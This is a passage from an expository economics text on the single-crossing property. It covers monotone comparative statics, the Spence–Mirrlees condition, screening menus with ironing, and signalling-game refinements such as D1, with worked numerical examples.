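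The transformation may also differ between types. Suppose a monopolist serves N identical customers, sells q units to each at a price P(q), and pays a total cost C(Nq). Dividing profit by N gives qP(q) − C(Nq)/N and doesn't change the best q. The cross-partial derivative in q and N is −qC″(Nq), so as the market grows, sales per customer rise if C is concave and fall if C is convex. Demand again doesn't affect the direction. Dividing by q instead would generally change the answer, because q is the choice and the firm would be maximising profit per unit sold.

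Changing the choice variable sometimes makes the check easier. If the monopolist chooses quantity rather than price, profit is qP(q) − cq, and the cross-partial derivative in quantity and cost is −1. This gives the earlier result that lower costs raise output, which *Comparative statics of monopoly pricing* (2000) states without requiring a unique best price. A competitive firm that chooses dozens of inputs can first find the cheapest way to produce each output x, at cost C(x). Its profit is then px − C(x), whose cross-partial derivative in output and the output price p is 1, so output rises with p under any technology.

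These methods require keeping track of which variable is the action. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) notes that single crossing, unlike increasing differences, is not symmetric in the two variables. Suppose that the low type gets 0 from the low action and 3 from the high one, while the high type gets 1 and 2. Both types gain from the higher action, so single crossing holds. But if type were the choice and action the parameter, moving to the higher type would raise the payoff by 1 at the low action and lower it by 1 at the high action, so single crossing would fail.

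### The slope condition when money is involved

In many incentive problems the value of money itself depends on the agent's type or action, so the payoff is not simply v(x, θ) + m. Let U(x, m, θ) be the payoff from action x and payment m, with U_m > 0. The slope of an indifference curve, with the action on the horizontal axis, is

dm/dx = −U_x/U_m.

With the action on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis, an agent's indifference curve has slope −U_x/U_m. If the action is costly, this slope is the extra pay per unit that the agent needs to do slightly more. The *Spence–Mirrlees condition* requires that, at every combination of action and money, the slope never rise with type. Equivalently, U_x/U_m never falls as type rises.

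For the payoff v(x, θ) + m, the ratio U_x/U_m is v_x, so the Spence–Mirrlees condition reduces to the cross-partial test. For other payoffs, the two tests can disagree. Suppose people differ only in wealth w, and the payoff from effort x and pay m is log(w + m) − x. The cross-partial derivative in effort and wealth is zero, but the slope of the indifference curve is w + m, so richer people need more pay for the same effort. A person needs pay of about 1.7 times their wealth to supply one unit of effort rather than none. That is 3.4 for someone with a wealth of 2 and 17 for someone with a wealth of 10, so an offer of 6 attracts only the poorer person. The Spence–Mirrlees condition holds here if lower wealth counts as a higher type.

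Shannon and Milgrom proved that the slope condition is equivalent to single crossing over combinations of action and money. They assume that U is continuously differentiable, that U_m is never zero, and that each indifference curve is connected.

It also requires a ranking of the combinations. The theorem uses the lexicographic order, which ranks combinations by action first and uses money only to break ties. So (x′, m′) is higher than (x, m) whenever x′ > x. If the actions are equal, the combination with more money is higher, and single crossing is automatic because every type prefers more money. The component-by-component order wouldn't work because it can't rank more work for less pay against less work for more pay.

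The proof tracks the higher type's payoff along the lower type's indifference curve. Suppose that the lower type θ weakly prefers (x′, m′) to (x, m), where x′ > x, and that some payment m\* would make θ indifferent between (x′, m\*) and (x, m).

1. Since θ weakly prefers (x′, m′), the payment m′ is at least m\*.
2. Move along θ's indifference curve from (x, m) to (x′, m\*). At each point, the curve supplies exactly the extra money that θ needs.
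3. By the Spence–Mirrlees condition, the higher type θ′ needs no more than that, so its payoff never falls along the way. Hence θ′ weakly prefers (x′, m\*) to (x, m).
4. Since m′ is at least m\*, θ′ also weakly prefers (x′, m′) to (x, m). If θ's preference was strict, m′ exceeds m\* and the preference of θ′ is strict too.

Conversely, suppose the higher type's curve is steeper than the lower type's at some point. Then a small increase in the action, with extra pay at a rate between the two slopes, attracts the lower type but not the higher one, which violates single crossing.

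This result applies to any payment schedule. If the schedule pays t(x) for action x, the agent maximises U(x, t(x), θ). Comparing actions x′ and x means comparing (x′, t(x′)) with (x, t(x)), and the theorem covers every such comparison. So U(x, t(x), θ) has the single-crossing property even if the schedule jumps, bends or falls. In the earlier example with gains of −1, 3 and 1, a charge of 2 destroyed single crossing because the original condition compared actions only with money held fixed.

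### The strict version

The *strict* Spence–Mirrlees condition requires the slope to fall strictly with type at every point. In *Strict Single Crossing and the Strict Spence-Mirrlees Condition*, Edlin and Shannon (1998) corrected the claim that this condition is equivalent to strict single crossing. Strictly falling slopes imply strict single crossing, because the higher type's payoff then rises strictly in step 3 of the proof, but strict single crossing does not imply strictly falling slopes.

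Strict single crossing can hold even when two types' indifference curves have the same slope at a point. For example, let the payoff be θ(x − 1)³ + m, where m is money, actions x run from 0 to 2, and types θ run from 1 to 2. Leaving money aside, the gain from moving from x to a higher action x′ is θ[(x′ − 1)³ − (x − 1)³]. The bracket is positive, so the gain rises strictly with type and strict single crossing holds. At x = 1 every type's indifference curve is flat, so two types' curves that meet there have the same slope, but they still cross only once. Equal slopes would break strict single crossing only if they persisted along a stretch of the curves, because the two types would then be indifferent between the same combinations of action and money.

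### When do choices rise strictly?

Even under strict single crossing, different types may choose the same action, which economists call *bunching*. A kink in the payment schedule is a common cause.

Suppose a worker of type θ bears a cost of x²/(2θ) to produce x units, so the marginal cost is x/θ. The employer pays 2 per unit for the first 4 units and 1 per unit after that. Strict single crossing holds for positive outputs because x/θ strictly decreases as θ rises.

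| Type | Output chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 |

Every type from 2 to 4 produces exactly 4 units. For type 3, the marginal cost at 4 units is 4/3, which is less than the 2 it earned on the last unit but more than the 1 it would earn on another. Indifference curves of different types can all touch the schedule at its corner, even though each has a different slope there.

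Bunching occurs at this kink because the pay rate falls there. If the employer instead paid 1 per unit for the first 4 units and 2 per unit after that, nobody would produce 4. Types below 8/3 would produce θ units and types above 8/3 would produce 2θ, so output would jump from about 2.7 to about 5.3 at θ = 8/3. In the next part of the theory, a principal may deliberately create bunching because of how types are distributed.

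A higher type chooses strictly more if the problem is smooth, the lower type's choice is not at the edge of the range, and the slope condition is strict at that choice. Let x\* be the lower type's choice. The lower type gains nothing from a small change in either direction, so the schedule's slope at x\* equals the slope of the lower type's indifference curve. The higher type's curve is strictly flatter there, so the higher type gains from doing slightly more, which rules out x\* as its best choice. Strict single crossing already rules out anything lower, so the higher type chooses more.

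This argument fails at the edge of the range, because the higher type may want to do more and be unable to. The argument also needs the strict slope condition, not just strict single crossing. In the cubic example, suppose the agent must pay 3(x − 1)² for choosing x. The payoff becomes (x − 1)²[θ(x − 1) − 3], which is zero at x = 1 and negative everywhere else. Every type chooses 1, although the problem is smooth and 1 is in the middle of the range. For this reason, Edlin and Shannon impose a stronger condition on derivatives in their work on strict monotonicity. Their results also cover some problems with binding constraints.

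A strict increase may be very small. If the employer smooths out the kink so that the pay rate falls continuously from 2 to 1 between 3.99 and 4.01 units, output rises strictly with type, but all types from 2 to 4 produce within 0.02 units of one another.

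## How does single crossing simplify the design of screening contracts?

A seller can make a good in different qualities for buyers who value quality differently. The seller knows how likely each type of buyer is but can't tell the buyers apart, so it posts a menu of qualities and prices and lets each buyer choose. A buyer of type θ who gets quality q at price p has the payoff v(q, θ) − p, and one who buys nothing gets zero. The seller earns p − c(q), where c(q) is the cost of production.

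Whatever menu the seller offers, each type of buyer picks some option from it. The seller could instead ask buyers to report their type and assign them the option that type would have picked, and no buyer would gain by claiming to be another type. By this argument, called the *revelation principle*, the seller only has to compare incentive-compatible contracts, each of which gives type θ a quality q(θ) at a price p(θ).

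Suppose that v has strictly increasing differences, which with linear money amounts to strict single crossing at every price schedule.

### Why checking neighbouring types is enough

With 100 types, incentive compatibility imposes 9,900 constraints, because each type must not gain by imitating any of the other 99. Under single crossing, the seller needs to check only 198 of them, two for each pair of adjacent types.

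Take three types, θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃, and suppose that no type gains by imitating a neighbour. By the two-type argument at the start, quality never falls from one type to the next. Since type θ₂ doesn't gain by imitating θ₁,

v(q₂, θ₂) − v(q₁, θ₂) ≥ p₂ − p₁.

Type θ₃ values the step from q₁ to q₂ at least as much as θ₂ does, so

v(q₂, θ₃) − v(q₁, θ₃) ≥ p₂ − p₁.

Type θ₃ therefore likes θ₂'s option at least as much as θ₁'s, and its own at least as much as θ₂'s, so it doesn't gain by imitating θ₁ either. The same reasoning applies to imitating higher types, and it extends to any number of types.

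The chain of local constraints works because the types lie along a line. If types have several dimensions, the local constraints may not be enough. The chain also needs single crossing, and without it the seller may have to consider other pairs of types directly. For example, *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (2026) proves optimality by putting weights on constraints between pairs of types.

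### Monotone quality and the envelope formula

When types fill an interval, no type has a next-door neighbour, and calculus takes over from the chain. Let R(θ) = v(q(θ), θ) − p(θ) be the payoff that type θ gets from its own option, which economists call its *rent*. Let θ₀ be the lowest type. If v is smooth, a contract is incentive compatible if and only if

1. quality q(θ) never falls as θ rises, and
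2. R(θ) = R(θ₀) + ∫ v_θ(q(s), s) ds, where the integral runs from θ₀ to θ.

The second condition is the *envelope formula*. A slightly higher type could buy the same option as the type just below it and would value it more, at the rate v_θ. The seller must therefore leave the higher type at least this much extra surplus, and the formula gives the exact amount. *Decomposable Principal-Agent Problems* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2004) attributes the result in this generality to Rochet and to Milgrom and Segal.

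Incentive compatibility implies the first condition by the two-type argument. To derive the second, take θ′ > θ. In terms of rents, the constraints that neither type gains by imitating the other are

v(q(θ), θ′) − v(q(θ), θ) ≤ R(θ′) − R(θ) ≤ v(q(θ′), θ′) − v(q(θ′), θ).

The left-hand side is how much more type θ′ values the quality q(θ) than type θ does, and the right-hand side is the same difference for q(θ′). If we divide by θ′ − θ and let θ′ approach θ, both outer terms approach v_θ(q(θ), θ) wherever q is continuous, so this is the slope of R there. Because q is nondecreasing, it has at most countably many jumps, which don't affect the integral.

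For the other direction, suppose both conditions hold and type θ considers taking the option meant for type r. By the envelope formula, its loss from doing so is

∫ [v_θ(q(s), s) − v_θ(q(r), s)] ds,

with the integral running from r to θ. If r is below θ, then every s in between gets at least the quality q(r). By increasing differences v_θ rises with quality, so the integrand is never negative. If r is above θ, the integrand is never positive, but the integral runs backwards, so the loss is again at least zero. No type gains by imitating any other, however distant.

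The envelope formula by itself is only a local condition. For smooth contracts, it says that p′(r) = v_q(q(r), r)q′(r), so that a type gains nothing from a small misreport. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proved a version of this equivalence that holds even when the contract jumps or the options are not numbers. To see how single crossing makes the local condition global, let type θ claim to be type r and then raise its claim slightly. Its payoff changes at the rate

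[v_q(q(r), θ) − v_q(q(r), r)] q′(r).

If quality rises with type, the payoff of an agent with true type θ rises or stays constant as the claimed type increases to θ, and falls or stays constant as it increases further.

A contract in which quality falls with type can satisfy the envelope formula and still let types gain by misreporting. Let v = θq, with types from 1 to 2, and give type θ the quality 3 − θ at the price 2.5 − θ²/2. Type 1.5 gets quality 1.5 at a price of 1.375, for a payoff of 0.875. A small misreport in either direction barely changes this payoff, but taking the option meant for type 1 (quality 2 at a price of 2) or type 2 (quality 1 at a price of 0.5) raises it to 1. Every type between 1 and 2 likes its assigned option less than any other on the menu.

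### The best menu

The characterisation removes prices from the seller's problem. Once the seller chooses a nondecreasing quality schedule and the lowest type's rent, the envelope formula determines everyone's rent and hence every price. If higher types get more out of any given quality, rent never falls with type, so every buyer is willing to take part as long as the lowest type is. The seller then sets the lowest type's rent to zero. Nöldeke and Samuelson point out that this step fails when the payoff is not monotonic in type, because the seller can't tell in advance which types will be indifferent between buying and not buying.

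Profit equals the total surplus, v(q, θ) − c(q), minus the buyer's rent. Let F(θ) be the share of buyers with types up to θ and f(θ) the density of types at θ. By the envelope formula, more quality for type θ raises the rent of every type above it, and those types make up a share 1 − F(θ) of buyers. Spreading this cost over the buyers at θ gives the *virtual surplus*,

v(q, θ) − c(q) − [(1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] v_θ(q, θ).

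The seller's expected profit is the average of this virtual surplus over types. If we set aside the monotonicity condition for now, the seller picks the quality that maximises virtual surplus for each type separately.

The standard example follows Mussa and Rosen's 1978 model of a monopolist selling a good in several qualities. Let the buyer's payoff be θq − p, let quality q cost q²/2 to make, and let types be uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The efficient quality, which maximises θq − q²/2, is θ. Since F(θ) = θ − 1 and f(θ) = 1, the virtual surplus is

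θq − q²/2 − (2 − θ)q = (2θ − 2)q − q²/2.

The buyer's *virtual value*, 2θ − 2, is the value of a unit of quality minus the rent that it gives to higher types. The best quality is q(θ) = 2θ − 2, which rises with θ, so the contract satisfies the monotonicity condition that the seller had set aside.

The rest follows from the envelope formula. The rent of type θ is the integral of 2s − 2 from 1 to θ, which is (θ − 1)². The price is θ(2θ − 2) − (θ − 1)² = θ² − 1. A buyer who gets quality q has type 1 + q/2, so the seller can post the tariff

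T(q) = q + q²/4

for qualities up to 2 and let buyers choose. To check, type θ maximises θq − q − q²/4. The first-order condition is θ − 1 − q/2 = 0, which gives q = 2θ − 2, and the payoff is concave in q, so this is the buyer's best choice.

| Type | Efficient quality | Quality sold | Price | Buyer's rent | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
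| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the highest type gets its efficient quality, because no type above it would gain rent. The seller could instead sell everyone the efficient quality by charging the production cost plus a fixed fee of 1/2, earning 1/2 from each buyer. The tariff above earns 2/3 per buyer on average, with less than 1/2 coming from types below about 1.29 and more from everyone else.

A seller's willingness to lower the quality sold to low types in order to charge high types more depends on its confidence in the distribution of types. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studied a seller who guards first against the least profitable type, then the next least profitable, and so on. This seller won't give up profit on a low type to gain it on a high one. With finitely many types and strictly increasing differences, its only optimal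 contract gives every type its efficient quality, at the highest prices that incentive compatibility and participation allow. The Mussa–Rosen seller faces the same single-crossing preferences, so the low quality in the Mussa–Rosen menu must come from the seller's beliefs and objective.

### When the seller pools types

Choosing quality separately for each type works only if the chosen quality never falls as type rises. Nöldeke and Samuelson show that it is sufficient for the virtual surplus to have increasing differences in quality and type. The Milgrom–Shannon theorem then applies a second time, to the seller's choice of quality for each type. For a buyer who values quality at θq, the condition is that the virtual value θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) never falls as θ rises. Single crossing in the buyer's preferences doesn't guarantee this.

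Suppose there are three types, 3, 4 and 5, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The payoff is still θq − p and the cost is still q²/2. The virtual value of type θ is θ − gH/f, where g is the gap to the next type, H is the total probability of all higher types, and f is the probability of type θ.

| Type | Probability | Virtual value | Quality sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 − 0.5/0.5 = 2 | 5/3 |
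| 4 | 0.1 | 4 − 0.4/0.1 = 0 | 5/3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |

Few buyers are type 4, and four times as many have a higher type. Raising the quality sold to type 4 therefore earns the seller little and means paying a lot more rent to type 5. If the seller could choose quality for each type separately, it would prefer 2, 0 and 5, in order from the lowest type to the highest.

No prices can make type 3 buy quality 2 while type 4 takes nothing. If quality 2 is priced at 6, the seller would have to pay 2 to keep type 4 from buying it. But type 3 gets a payoff of zero from buying quality 2 at that price, so it would also choose to take nothing and receive the payment.

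The best the seller can do is to treat types 3 and 4 alike. If type 4 got strictly more quality than type 3, the seller would gain by reducing it, since type 4's virtual value is zero. So the two get the same quality q, which maximises

0.5(2q − q²/2) + 0.1(0 − q²/2) = q − 0.3q².

The solution is q = 5/3, the probability-weighted average of the two virtual values. The price is 5, which leaves type 3 with no rent and type 4 with 5/3. Type 5 gets quality 5 at a price of 65/3, and expected profit is about 5.83. This procedure is called *ironing* because it flattens a stretch where the virtual value falls. With a continuum of types, the seller also averages virtual values, but over a range of types.

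The preferences in this example satisfy strict single crossing, and the pooling comes entirely from the distribution of types. If the three types were equally likely, their virtual values would be 1, 3 and 5, and the seller would sell each type a different quality. Several types also chose the same output under the kinked pay schedule in the earlier example, but that schedule was given, whereas here the seller chooses to pool. Costs can also lead to pooling. In an example from Nöldeke and Samuelson, serving type θ adds αθ to the cost of each unit, so higher types are more expensive to serve. The expression (1 − α)θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) must then not fall as θ rises, a condition that is harder to satisfy when α is larger.

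There is also a way to find the best menu that needs no ironing. Nöldeke and Samuelson, extending a method of Goldman, Leland and Sibley, let the seller price quality one small increment at a time. For the increment at level x, the seller chooses the lowest type that will buy it, charges that type's value for it, and sells it to every higher type as well. In the three-type example, the profit per unit at level x is

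- 3 − x if all types buy,
- 0.5(4 − x) if types 4 and 5 buy, and
- 0.4(5 − x) if only type 5 buys.

The seller's profit on the increment at x is highest at a price of 3 up to x = 5/3, and at a price of 5 from there to x = 5. So every type buys the first 5/3 units at 3 each, and only type 5 buys the rest, at 5 each. Type 4 is never the lowest buyer of any increment, so it gets the same quality as type 3. In the uniform example, the seller chooses θ to maximise (θ − x)(2 − θ) at each level x. This gives θ = 1 + x/2, which is the slope of the tariff q + q²/4 at q = x.

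The method requires that the lowest buyer's type never fall as x rises, which is again a monotone choice problem. In their model with continuous types, Nöldeke and Samuelson show that the relevant single-crossing condition holds exactly when the virtual surplus is strictly concave in quality. This step therefore depends on concavity, which the argument that buyers' choices rise with type did not use.

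### When money doesn't enter linearly

A buyer's willingness to pay may depend on how much it has already paid, for instance because the purchase takes up much of its wealth. In *The Implementation Duality*, Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018) argue that models in which utility is linear in money fit poorly when the stakes are large enough for such effects, or risk aversion, to matter. They prove that the central result still holds without this linearity. If strict single crossing holds over combinations of quality and price, a quality schedule can be made incentive compatible through prices if and only if quality never falls with type.

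One half of this result restates the monotone choice theorem. The other half, that suitable prices exist for every nondecreasing schedule, is easy to prove for a finite number of types.

1. Take any qualities q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … and set any price for the lowest type.
2. Set each further price so that the type it is meant for is indifferent between its own option and the option just below.
3. Since that type weakly prefers its own option to the one below, single crossing implies that every higher type does too. Going down one step at a time, no type gains by imitating a lower one.
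4. If any lower type strictly preferred the higher of the two options, the type in step 2 would strictly prefer it too. But that type is indifferent, so no type gains by imitating a higher one.

Step 3 follows from the weak half of the single-crossing property, and step 4 follows from the strict half. The only other requirement is that the price in step 2 exists.

In the earlier example with wealth, the payoff is log(w + m) − x, where w is wealth, m is pay and x is effort, and poorer people are higher types. Suppose an employer wants efforts of 0, 1 and 2 from people with wealth of 10, 5 and 2, respectively. If the employer pays nothing for no effort, applying step 2 of the construction twice gives pay of about 8.59 for one unit of effort and 26.79 for two.

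| Wealth | Payoff from effort 0 | Payoff from effort 1 | Payoff from effort 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Each person's intended effort is among their best choices.

With a continuum of types there is no "option just below", and the proof used for linear money no longer works. That proof compared v_θ at two qualities and used increasing differences to determine the sign of the comparison. Sinander explains that when money isn't linear, the derivative of the payoff with respect to type may also depend on the price, so single crossing doesn't directly determine the sign. In the wealth example, the derivative with respect to wealth is 1/(w + m), which depends on pay but not on effort.

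Economists have avoided this problem with steadily weaker assumptions. Guesnerie and Laffont (1984) covered schedules that are smooth except at isolated points, assuming that the payoff is twice continuously differentiable and that the price of a marginal unit of quality grows at most linearly with the amount already paid. Nöldeke and Samuelson's 2018 result needs only a continuous payoff, types and qualities that form intervals, and prices that can offset any difference in quality. Sinander kept some smoothness in type but allowed options that are not numbers. For example, a seller of information can implement any schedule that gives higher types more informative signals if preferences satisfy a suitable version of single crossing.

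Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, removed almost all of the remaining conditions. They assume only that a higher price is always worse for the buyer and that, for every type, any change in quality can be offset by some change in price. Single crossing is then necessary and sufficient for every nondecreasing schedule to have suitable prices, whatever payoff the seller fixes for one chosen type. Their proof uses cycles of imitation, in which one type copies a second, the second copies a third, and so on back to the first. Suitable prices exist if no such cycle leaves the first type better off. When a type in the cycle is higher than both of its neighbours, or lower than both, leaving it out never reduces the gain from the cycle. Removing such types one by one reduces every cycle to two types, and single crossing directly rules out a gain from a two-type cycle.

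Under strict single crossing, the best contract always leaves some type no better off than if it had bought nothing, because the seller can lower one type's payoff to that level and still find prices that implement the same qualities. When utility is linear in money, the same result holds without single crossing, because the seller can raise every price by the same amount without changing anyone's choice. Without linearity, a uniform increase can change choices, and Nöldeke and Samuelson give an example without single crossing in which the best contract leaves every type strictly better off than if it had bought nothing.

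The virtual-value formula generally doesn't hold when the value of quality depends on what the buyer pays, because it relies on the envelope formula to express rents in terms of quality alone. In this case, the price appears on both sides of the envelope formula, and a change in one type's quality can alter the prices and rents of all higher types in ways that depend on the whole schedule. Quality still must not fall with type, but the seller can no longer choose the best quality for each type separately.

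## Does single crossing make higher types send higher signals?

A screening seller commits to a price schedule before buyers choose. In a signalling problem, the informed side, the *sender*, moves first, and nobody commits to a schedule. The *receiver* sees the signal, forms a belief about the sender's type and chooses its best response. In equilibrium, each type sends its best signal given these responses, and the receiver's beliefs about every signal sent are correct. Equilibrium doesn't restrict beliefs about signals that nobody sends, because no evidence can contradict them.

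### Spence's example as an equilibrium

Suppose, as before, that a worker's productivity θ is 1 or 2 and that education e costs e/θ, but that competition now forces employers to pay each worker's expected productivity. If the two types choose different levels of education, the low type is paid 1 and therefore chooses none. The high type chooses some level e and is paid 2. Again, neither type wants to imitate the other if e lies between 1 and 2. At the lowest such level, e = 1, the low type's payoff is 1 and the high type's is 1.5. For any two productivities θ₁ < θ₂ and the same cost function, the lowest level is (θ₂ − θ₁)θ₁, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024).

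The high type can also end up at a higher level, such as 1.5. If employers believe that anyone with less than 1.5 units is a low type, nobody chooses 1.2, so nothing contradicts that belief. Spence noted that raising the required level hurts the high type and leaves the low type unaffected. In other equilibria, called pooling equilibria, both types choose the same level. If a share q of workers are low types, the common wage is 2 − q. Any common level up to 1 − q is possible if employers believe that a worker with any other level is a low type.

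In all of these equilibria, the high type gets at least as much education as the low type. Employers' beliefs determine a wage schedule w(e), and the payoff w(e) − e/θ has strict single crossing whatever that schedule is. The monotone choice theorem therefore applies to each equilibrium, but it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

### What single crossing adds to restrictions on beliefs

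Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, narrowed the list by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected signal. In the equilibrium where the high type gets 1.5 units of education, its payoff is 1.25. If an employer meets someone with 1.2 units instead, a low type could get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 from that choice, less than the 1 it already has, while a high type could get 1.4. Under the *intuitive criterion*, the employer must conclude that this person is a high type and pay 2. The high type would then do better by switching to 1.2 units, so the criterion rules out this equilibrium.

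With three types, the intuitive criterion is often too weak. Suppose productivities are 1, 2 and 3, and the types choose 0, 1.2 and 3.2 units of education, for payoffs of 1, 1.4 and about 1.93. The middle type would prefer to choose 1.1 units if employers still paid it 2. But the lowest type could also gain from choosing 1.1 if an employer mistook that type for the highest and paid 3, so the criterion lets employers attribute 1.1 to the lowest type.

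*Criterion D1* builds on the "divine equilibrium" of Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987). It compares the responses that would make each type willing to send an unexpected signal. If every response that would make one type at least as well off as in equilibrium would make some other type strictly better off, the receiver must put no probability on the first type. At 1.1 units, the three types need wages of at least 2.1, 1.95 and about 2.3 to do as well as in equilibrium. The middle type needs the lowest wage, so employers must attribute 1.1 units to it and pay 2. Since this exceeds 1.95, the middle type gains by cutting back to 1.1 units, and the equilibrium fails D1.

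Single crossing makes this comparison predictable. Suppose type θ′ chooses e in equilibrium and earns w, and consider a higher level e″ that nobody chooses.

1. Type θ′ gains from e″ at any wage above w + (e″ − e)/θ′.
2. A lower type θ could also have chosen e, so its equilibrium payoff is at least w − e/θ. It therefore needs a wage of at least w + (e″ − e)/θ.
3. Since θ is below θ′, the second wage is higher. Any wage that would satisfy the lower type would more than satisfy θ′.

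Under D1, an employer who sees e″ can therefore rule out every type below θ′, which breaks up pools. Suppose the two original types are equally common and both choose no education, so each earns 1.5. By getting 0.1 units of education, the high type would show that it isn't the low type and earn 2, for a payoff of 1.95.

Cho and Sobel (1990) proved a general version in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*. They assume that every type prefers higher responses, that the receiver has one best response to each belief, and that this response rises as the belief shifts towards higher types. Under their single-crossing condition, if a lower type is willing to send a higher signal for the response it brings, every higher type strictly gains from doing so. Types can then pool only at the highest signal available. If a sufficiently costly signal exists, they separate completely, and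 each type gets the highest payoff it can without lower types imitating it. With productivities 1, 2 and 3, education levels are 0, 1 and 3.

The limit on signals can lead both types to choose the same level. If no school offers more than 0.3 units and half of workers are low types, both types take 0.3 and earn 1.5. The low type's payoff is then 1.2, more than it would get by revealing itself, and the high type can't distinguish itself by taking more education. Cho and Sobel also showed that gaps between the available signals can keep both types at the same level. If workers can choose only 0 or 1.5 units and one worker in ten is a low type, everyone chooses 0 and earns 1.9. Choosing 1.5 units would give the high type a payoff of only 1.25, even at a wage of 2.

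D1 also gives an awkward result for this last population when workers can choose any level. It selects separation at e = 1, with payoffs of 1 and 1.5, although both types would get 1.9 by pooling at zero. Cho and Sobel acknowledge that the separating signals depend on which types are possible and not on how common they are, so adding a very rare type can change the prediction drastically.

Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning itself, and Zeng (2025) explains the objection in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. Suppose everyone pools at zero and then someone chooses 0.15 units. Only a high type could gain from this, so the employer pays 2. But if high types now choose 0.15, anyone left at zero must be a low type and earns 1, so low types will choose 0.15 too. The wage there falls back to 1.9, and the high type ends up with 1.825, less than it started with. Zeng's alternative criterion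 selects the equilibrium that the high type likes best, which is pooling if at most half of workers are low types and separation otherwise. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, defend D1's choice on other grounds by showing that only the least-cost separating outcome is immune to a certain kind of deviation, one that would benefit a particular set of types and no others, whatever the receiver believed about which of them had deviated.

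The two sides disagree about whether types separate or pool. In both outcomes, the high type gets at least as much education as the low type.

### Why wages are a special case

Education brings a higher wage, and a wage of 2 is worth exactly 1 more than a wage of 1 to either type. To see how much depends on this, let the sender's payoff be b(r, θ) − c(s, θ), where s is the signal, r is the response, b is the benefit from the response and c is the cost of the signal. Suppose the types are the wrong way round, so that the low type θ sends the higher signal s′ and gets r′, while the high type θ′ sends s and gets r. Each prefers its own signal and response to the other's. Adding the two inequalities, as in the two-type argument for menus, gives

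[c(s′, θ) − c(s, θ)] − [c(s′, θ′) − c(s, θ′)] ≤ [b(r′, θ) − b(r, θ)] − [b(r′, θ′) − b(r, θ′)].

The left side is how much more the higher signal costs the low type than the high type, which is positive under the usual assumption. The right side is how much more the low type gains than the high type from getting r′ instead of r. With wages, the right side is zero because the money terms cancel, as they did for menus, so the reversal is impossible. If the response is a job or a purchase, the low type may value r′ more than the high type does, so the reversal can't be ruled out.

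The argument assumes that the wage depends only on the signal. If employers also see other evidence of ability, the most able workers may signal less than those of medium ability, a pattern economists call countersignalling.

### The coder and the manager

Liu and Pei (2020), in *Monotone equilibria in signaling games*, give an example of this reversal. A student privately knows whether they are a coder or a manager by temperament. The student takes either a master's degree in statistics or an MBA, and an employer who sees only the degree then hires the student as a data analyst or an account manager. The student's and the employer's payoffs are always equal.

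| Student's type and degree | Payoff to each if hired as analyst | Payoff to each if hired as account manager |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, statistics | 4 | 2 |
| Coder, MBA | 3 | 1 |
| Manager, statistics | 1 | 3 |
| Manager, MBA | 2 | 4 |

Let the coder be the higher type, statistics the higher signal and the analyst's job the higher response. For a given job, the coder gains 1 by taking statistics instead of the MBA, and the manager loses 1. For a given degree, the coder gains 2 from the analyst's job and the manager loses 2. Both players' payoffs therefore have strictly increasing differences between the type and each action. Liu and Pei call the payoffs strictly supermodular, although for a given type the degree and the job don't affect each other's value.

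In the obvious equilibrium, the coder studies statistics and becomes an analyst, the manager takes the MBA and becomes an account manager, and everyone gets 4. But there is another equilibrium in which the coder takes the MBA and the manager studies statistics. The employer hires MBA graduates as analysts and statistics graduates as account managers. Nobody wants to change:

- The coder gets 3 from the MBA and the analyst's job. Studying statistics would lead to the account manager's job and a payoff of 2.
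- The manager gets 3 from statistics and the account manager's job. The MBA would lead to the analyst's job and a payoff of 2.
- An employer who meets an MBA graduate knows that this is a coder, who is worth 3 as an analyst and 1 as an account manager.
- An employer who meets a statistics graduate knows that this is a manager, who is worth 3 as an account manager and 1 as an analyst.

Each student takes the degree they like less to get the job they want. If the coder switched to statistics, they would gain 1 from the degree but lose 2 from the job. Single crossing with the job held fixed doesn't cover this comparison, just as single crossing with money held fixed didn't cover menus with a charge for the higher action.

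Criterion D1 and similar refinements can't remove the reversed equilibrium, because they restrict beliefs about signals that nobody sends, and here students take both degrees. Every deviation also strictly lowers the deviator's payoff, so the equilibrium survives small changes in the payoffs. Cho and Sobel's result doesn't apply because its single-crossing condition, which lets the response change along with the signal, fails in this game.

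The reversal can occur even when all types rank the jobs the same way, as in a second game from Liu and Pei where every pair of variables is strictly complementary. As a simpler example, suppose that statistics is harder than the MBA, at an extra cost of 1 to the coder and 2 to the manager. The account manager's job is worth more than the other job to both of them, by 0.5 to the coder and 3 to the manager. If employers again give that job to statistics graduates, the manager gains 3 − 2 = 1 by taking statistics, while the coder would lose 0.5. So only the manager takes it, even though its extra cost is twice as high for the manager.

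### A condition that prevents the reversal

Liu and Pei call the sender's payoff *monotone-supermodular* if

1. every type strictly prefers lower signals, for a given response,
2. every type strictly prefers higher responses, for a given signal,
3. a higher signal costs higher types strictly less, and
4. a higher response is worth at least as much to higher types.

The original coder–manager game violates the first two requirements. The version with the harder degree violates the second requirement, because everyone prefers the account manager's job, which counts as the lower response. Relabelling that job as the higher response would violate the fourth requirement, because the coder, who is the higher type, gains less from it than the manager does. Liu and Pei give counterexamples showing that no part of the condition is superfluous, though they don't show that the whole condition is necessary.

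If the receiver has only two responses, good and bad, the condition makes every equilibrium monotone. The receiver may randomise, so let p(s) be the chance of the good response after signal s. Suppose, for contradiction, that a type θ sometimes sends s′ and a higher type θ′ sometimes sends a lower signal s.

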